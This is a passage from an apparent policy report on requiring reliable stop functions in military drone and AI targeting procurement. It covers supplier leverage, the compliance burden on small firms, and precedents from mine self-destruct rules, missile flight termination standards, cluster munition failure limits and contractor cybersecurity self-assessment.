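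A buyer that depends on one supplier has less bargaining power when it wants a new safety feature. Suppose a ministry would have to spend $50 million to switch to another targeting platform, and its present supplier asks $30 million to add a stop function that costs $5 million to build. The ministry would probably pay, because switching would cost more. If a second platform were already running in one command and switching cost only $10 million, the supplier could not ask for much more than $10 million.

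A ministry can lower the cost of switching suppliers by keeping its own copies of test data and requiring standard connections between the model and the rest of the system. It would still have to repeat the stopping tests with the new model, so its cost estimate should include them. It can also insist on the important stops before the first deployment, when it does not yet depend on any supplier.

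The same episode shows that a determined buyer can act against a supplier it depends on. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting and excluded its maker within days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon was willing to accept the disruption of replacing a product it valued to win a dispute over contract terms, and it could do the same over a stop that didn't work.

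### What compliance costs a small firm

Many compliance costs are similar for small and large firms, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment under its cybersecurity certification programme would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000.

Testing whether a drone can stop an attack would have the same effect. If each staged attack cost €2,000, the 299 trials needed to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100 would cost €598,000. A firm that sold 20,000 drones would add about €30 to the price of each. A firm that sold 500 would add €1,196, or about 6 per cent of the price of a €20,000 drone, and might leave the market.

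A ministry could let small firms use a government range for free, or pay for the trials as part of a prototype contract. It could also accept 59 clean trials for drones that only fly over empty desert, which would cut the small firm's cost to €236 per drone. If several firms used the same timer, they could share one set of bench tests, although each firm would still need to show that the timer worked in its own drone.

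Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake. A drone from a company with twelve employees can hit the wrong vehicle as easily as one from Rheinmetall, and a large firm could avoid the rule by buying its software from an exempt supplier.

### The pressure to buy faster

Industry and the Pentagon's leaders both want purchasing to take less time. Palantir and Anduril stress how quickly AI products develop, and Palantir was among the firms that objected to parts of the GSA's clause. Suppliers can take such complaints to the Pentagon's monthly waiver board, for instance by saying that a stopping test would delay delivery by eight weeks.

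Some of the complaints are fair. An army under attack may be better off with a decent interceptor this month than an excellent one next year, and officials sometimes ask for documents that nobody reads. But a standard list of requirements could save time if it replaced each office's separate questions, and if the list were published, suppliers could begin testing before the tender. The army could also buy a first batch for restricted use while the remaining tests continued, instead of waiving them.

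Industry sometimes opposes giving the buyer full discretion over terms. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Their members sell to the government and benefit from knowing what it may demand. A public standard with a fixed start date might suit some of them better than terms that a defence secretary can change in a three-day ultimatum, though they would surely argue about its contents.

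### Which firms would gain from a strict standard

A strict standard would help firms that already spend money on safety. Suppose two drones cost €20,000 each, and one maker adds a reliable stop function for €1,000. If the army buys on price alone, that maker loses the sale. But if the army requires the function on every drone and the rival has to spend €2,000 to add it, the first maker's drone is €1,000 cheaper and wins.

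Developers of general-purpose models face similar competition. Altman told employees that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A common requirement would reduce that rival's advantage, because it would have to build the same stops. Anthropic might also gain if it could return to the market, since it would lose less business by warning about unreliable uses if every bidder had to pass the same test.

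Large suppliers with their own ranges could spread the cost of tests over many sales. Anduril, with more than 200 test engineers, would produce the evidence more easily than a start-up. A small firm could also do well by specialising in one part, such as a tested timer or a tool for replaying recorded attacks, and selling it to many drone makers. Independent laboratories would have more work.

Firms that compete mainly on price and firms whose recognition software can't distinguish a launcher from a bus are the most likely to lose. But a large supplier might support expensive test methods because smaller rivals can't afford them. The army can limit this by specifying the miss rate and letting firms propose cheaper ways to prove it, while its own testers decide whether the proof is good enough.

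## What happened when earlier safety requirements were put on arms suppliers

Governments have set numerical safety requirements for arms suppliers before, and some of these resemble the entries in a stopping-condition standard. The requirements have covered land mines, missiles on test ranges, cluster munitions and suppliers' own computer networks, with very different results.

### Mines that stop working after 120 days

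The nearest thing to a published stopping condition for a weapon is in an annex to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered over an area by aircraft, rockets or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

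If an army scatters 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to be live on day 31 but no more than ten on day 120. If none of the remaining mines blew up between those dates, the backup would have to disable 99 out of every 100. The protocol defines this backup as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. When the battery runs out, the mine stops working without having to detect anything or receive a signal. A drone whose software approval expires would work on the same principle.

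Mines that soldiers lay by hand have to meet the same limits, unless the army fences off and monitors the area to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages. Governments discussed stricter rules for these mines in 2006, but a United Nations paper from the talks lists their "active life" among the most controversial issues.

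A country that could not comply immediately could defer compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already made. In the meantime, any mines it scattered had to meet at least one of the two requirements, and it could not export any below the full standard. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

Governments mostly check their own compliance. They report each year on matters such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and a group of experts considers issues arising from the reports, according to a United Nations conference document. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and the annex does not give a test method or a sample size. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 mines fail, a tester would need to leave almost 3,000 mines for 120 days each and find no failures.

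The limits haven't changed since 1996, and the United Nations lists 107 parties to the protocol, but this isn't strong evidence that the limits changed what suppliers built. American manufacturers were already making scatterable mines with self-destruct timers, so the annex required something that already existed. Most countries then banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Without inspections, outsiders can't verify much of the compliance.

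One of the protocol's disclosure rules would suit drones. Armies must record the self-destruction times of the mines they scatter and, after the fighting, share their records of mines in areas they no longer control. They may withhold the records while either side still has forces on the other's territory. An army could keep a drone's exact thresholds secret during a war and give them to investigators afterwards.

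### Missiles that end their own flight

A missile that goes off course during a test could hit a town. American test ranges can therefore require a flight termination system, which ends the flight by cutting the thrust, breaking up the missile or making it unable to glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a public document usually called RCC 319, sets out how to design and test these systems.

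The system must have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Suppliers don't have to destroy 3,000 missiles to prove this, because the ranges consider the requirement met if they follow the rest of the standard, which covers design, component tests and checks of the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore more a design target than a measured result, and it relies on the ranges' long experience of which designs work. A drone buyer can't do the same with recognition software, because nobody has comparable experience with it.

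Parts of the standard address problems that would also arise with a drone's stop function. If a missile is set to end its flight when it loses its command link, the time it waits before doing so has to suit its performance. Engineers can reduce false stops by connecting two receivers so that neither ends the flight until both have detected a failure. The default response to a software failure depends on the phase of the mission. It is to disable the termination system before launch and once the vehicle is in orbit, and to end the flight in between. A drone's list of stopping conditions could divide its mission into phases in the same way.

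An autonomous flight termination system uses an onboard computer to decide whether to end a flight, without waiting for a safety officer's command. It may replace the command link only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The computer needs at least two independent tracking sources, and it must end the flight if the vehicle violates preset safety limits, behaves erratically or starts to break up. Range safety staff approve the software's requirements and design, and take part in code reviews. Unless they agree otherwise, no subprogram may exceed 200 lines of executable code, and tests must cover every path through it.

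The standard is written for use in contracts. It sets performance requirements and recommends a solution for many of them. The recommended solution is binding unless the range safety office accepts an alternative proposed by the supplier. A waiver request must include a plan to meet the requirement by the time the waiver expires. Lifetime waivers are allowed only when compliance is practically impossible. A range that took no part in granting a waiver can restore the original requirement. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, sets no time limit on waivers for autonomous weapons.

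This is the most durable of the four cases. The same reliability figure appears in the rules for commercial launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). According to a Federal Aviation Administration notice in the Federal Register (2025), software on automated termination units for some launches typically falls under an appendix to the 2019 edition of RCC 319. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* also applies the standard, with minor changes, to termination systems at the Esrange Space Center in Sweden.

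The ranges adjust the details but keep the main requirement. For example, the 2025 edition relaxed the required accuracy of battery temperature monitoring from 0.25 to 1 degree Celsius. Systems that a range has already approved generally don't have to meet a new edition unless the supplier changes them significantly, or a newly discovered hazard or an accident investigation justifies it.

A false stop does less harm on a missile range than in war. It can destroy an expensive missile and delay a programme, but it doesn't leave troops undefended. The range safety office is responsible for protecting people nearby and doesn't need the missile to reach its target. An army that tests its own drones needs them to work, so its testers are under more pressure to accept a stop mechanism of doubtful reliability.

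### The 1 per cent limit on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Pentagon limited the failure rate to 1 per cent, but the range of weapons covered by the limit changed twice.

| Policy | Limit | Existing stocks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | A goal of at least 99% working, for new submunitions | Exempt | Waivers possible |
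| June 2008 | After 2018, no use of weapons that leave more than 1% unexploded | Nearly all to leave the active stockpile by the end of 2018 | None after 2018 |
| November 2017 | New purchases must meet the 1% limit or have advanced safety features | Kept until enough replacements exist | Commanders may use older weapons |

According to Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock*, the 2001 policy applied to submunitions that reached a full-rate production decision in fiscal 2005 or later. It gave suppliers almost four years to prepare but did not cover weapons already in storage.

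The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Munitions System Reliability* (2005) that refitting those stocks could easily cost billions of dollars and might introduce new faults. The board also found that the Pentagon had no systematic way to measure failure rates in combat. Many tests took place in limited conditions, whereas real submunitions land in mud, catch in trees or spend years in storage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), some manufacturers claimed that 2 to 5 per cent of their submunitions failed, while clearance specialists often reported 10 to 30 per cent.

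Even a weapon that met the limit could leave many submunitions unexploded. In the board's example, a launcher fires 12 rockets with 644 submunitions each, or 7,728 in total. At a 1 per cent failure rate, about 77 would remain unexploded. Older American submunitions failed between 2 and 14 per cent of the time, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025), which would leave between 155 and 1,082. A buyer that sets a percentage for missed stops should multiply it by the number of attacks it expects.

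The limit affected purchases. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead because up to 5 per cent of its submunitions failed. The Air Force had a weapon that complied, but Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the United States last budgeted for producing new cluster munitions in 2007. The Pentagon had given itself ten years to replace most of its stock, and then bought few replacements.

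Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that the Pentagon indefinitely suspended the ban 13 months before it was due to start. In its new memorandum, the Pentagon blamed years of budgets that "under-invested in replacement systems" and cited adversaries' new capabilities. Officials also argued that the existing weapons might be needed in a war with North Korea. An analyst quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions* defended the change as a way to avoid a "self-imposed capability gap" while the services developed better weapons. That gap was real by 2017, but the Pentagon had known since 2008 when the ban would start and could have done more to prevent the gap.

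The limit still applied to new purchases after the reversal, but with an added alternative. According to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster*, weapons that miss the 1 per cent limit are accepted if they can disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes. The Army now wants to make 30,000 new cluster shells a year, and Army Contracting Command described one of the new models as compliant with the Pentagon's policy. So the requirement still influences what suppliers design, years after the Pentagon abandoned the deadline for its own stock.

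Congress wrote a similar limit into export law. A 2009 act allows transfers of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remain unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", and later spending laws repeated the limit. Under that wording, tests on hard, dry ground alone are not enough. Putting the number in a statute made it harder to set aside, but in 2023 President Biden used a separate waiver power to send Ukraine older shells that did not meet the limit.

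The case is a warning against banning existing drone stock on a fixed date without money for replacements. An army with 50,000 drones that lack a reliable stop would probably waive such a rule in a crisis. A rule that covered only new orders would be easier to keep, especially with a budget for replacing some of the old drones each year.

### Suppliers that graded their own security

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules show how suppliers can behave when they assess themselves, although the rules don't concern weapons. Contracts required firms that handled sensitive unclassified military information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but the firms judged their own compliance. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently use even basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

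From late 2020 many of these firms had to report a score, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The case shows that a supplier's self-reported score can be wrong by 246 points without the customer noticing, though a single case doesn't show how common such errors were.

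The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme adds outside assessors. The first version, announced in 2020, would have sent an assessor to nearly every supplier. The Pentagon scaled this back in 2021 after complaints about the cost, and let firms with less sensitive information continue to assess themselves. The requirement began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline for the security measures.

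The first year relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessments were due to become a regular condition of contracts involving more sensitive information from 10 November 2026, and it is too early to tell whether they have improved compliance. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official must confirm every year that the firm still complies. The Pentagon estimates that the assessment costs a small firm roughly $105,000, excluding the security measures, which the firm should already have had in place.

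Tens of thousands of firms are expected to need an outside assessment, so the programme also depends on having enough assessors. A ministry that required outside tests of stop functions would face the same problem on a smaller scale. It should make sure laboratories and test ranges can handle the work before the requirement takes effect, or it will have to choose between delaying weapons and waiving tests.

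### Which requirements lasted

| Case | Measurable limit | Outside check | Legal force | Product available at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 10% at 30 days, 1 in 1,000 at 120 days | Governments' own reports | Treaty | Yes | Limits unchanged, compliance hard to verify |
| Flight termination | 0.999 at 95% confidence | Range safety office | Contracts and range authority | Yes | Still in force and used abroad |
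| Cluster munitions | 1% unexploded | None in combat | Pentagon policy, plus a law on exports | Very few | Ban on older stock dropped, limit on purchases loosened |
| Cybersecurity | 110 requirements with a score | None at first, now being introduced | Contract clause | Yes | Poor compliance under self-assessment, later results unclear |

All four requirements were measurable, so being measurable does not by itself explain why some lasted. Legal force doesn't explain it either, because the cybersecurity duty was in contracts from the beginning and firms still fell short. Flight termination is the only case in which an outside body checks the work and can withhold approval before each flight. That feature probably matters most, although four cases are too few to separate its effect from those of other features.

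Whether a government keeps its own rule seems to depend most on whether compliant products are available. Mine makers could already fit timers and batteries when governments agreed on the annex. As the deadline approached, the Pentagon had few cluster munitions that met the 1 per cent limit, so enforcing the limit would have meant giving up most of its stock. Before a ministry sets a date for a stopping condition, it should find out whether any supplier can meet the condition and how many compliant drones it could buy by that date.

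A supplier that has paid to comply with a requirement has a reason to oppose any change that would let in cheaper rivals. The Pentagon bought so few new cluster munitions after 2007 that hardly any firm had such sales to protect. Regular orders for drones with a reliable stop function would give manufacturers a stake in keeping the requirement.

### How far a timer resembles learning software

A mine's timer and a drone's recognition software fail in different ways. If one timer in 1,000 has a bad component, an army that scatters 1,000 mines can expect about one failure. If the recognition software mistakes a certain bus for a missile launcher, 1,000 drones running that software may all make the same mistake. Timers can share faults too, for example when a factory produces a bad batch, but an army can recall that batch and keep using the rest.

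Cluster munitions are a useful comparison because their failure rates, like those of drones, depend on the surroundings. The difference between manufacturers' figures and those of clearance teams is a reasonable warning that a drone's failure rate could also change once it leaves the test range. An opponent can also deliberately cause recognition software to fail, as with the tarpaulin in the earlier example.

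The software rules in RCC 319 also work less well for a model that has learned from images. Testing every path through a short program can reveal a mistake in its instructions. But a neural network may run the same sequence of calculations on every image, so testing it on one image could cover the whole path and reveal almost nothing about how it handles others. Small changes are also harder to review. An engineer can read a revised line of code, but retraining may alter millions of numbers at once. A three-year certificate, as under CMMC, would last far too long for software that a supplier retrains every month.

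The older methods do suit stops that depend on time, position, a radio link or an approved software version. An autonomous flight termination system needs only the missile's position and the set limits, not the reason the missile left its course. A drone could carry a similar unit, separate from its recognition software, that disarms the warhead outside the permitted area. The unit would not prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle inside that area, and none of the four cases includes a requirement that depends on a machine recognising its target correctly.
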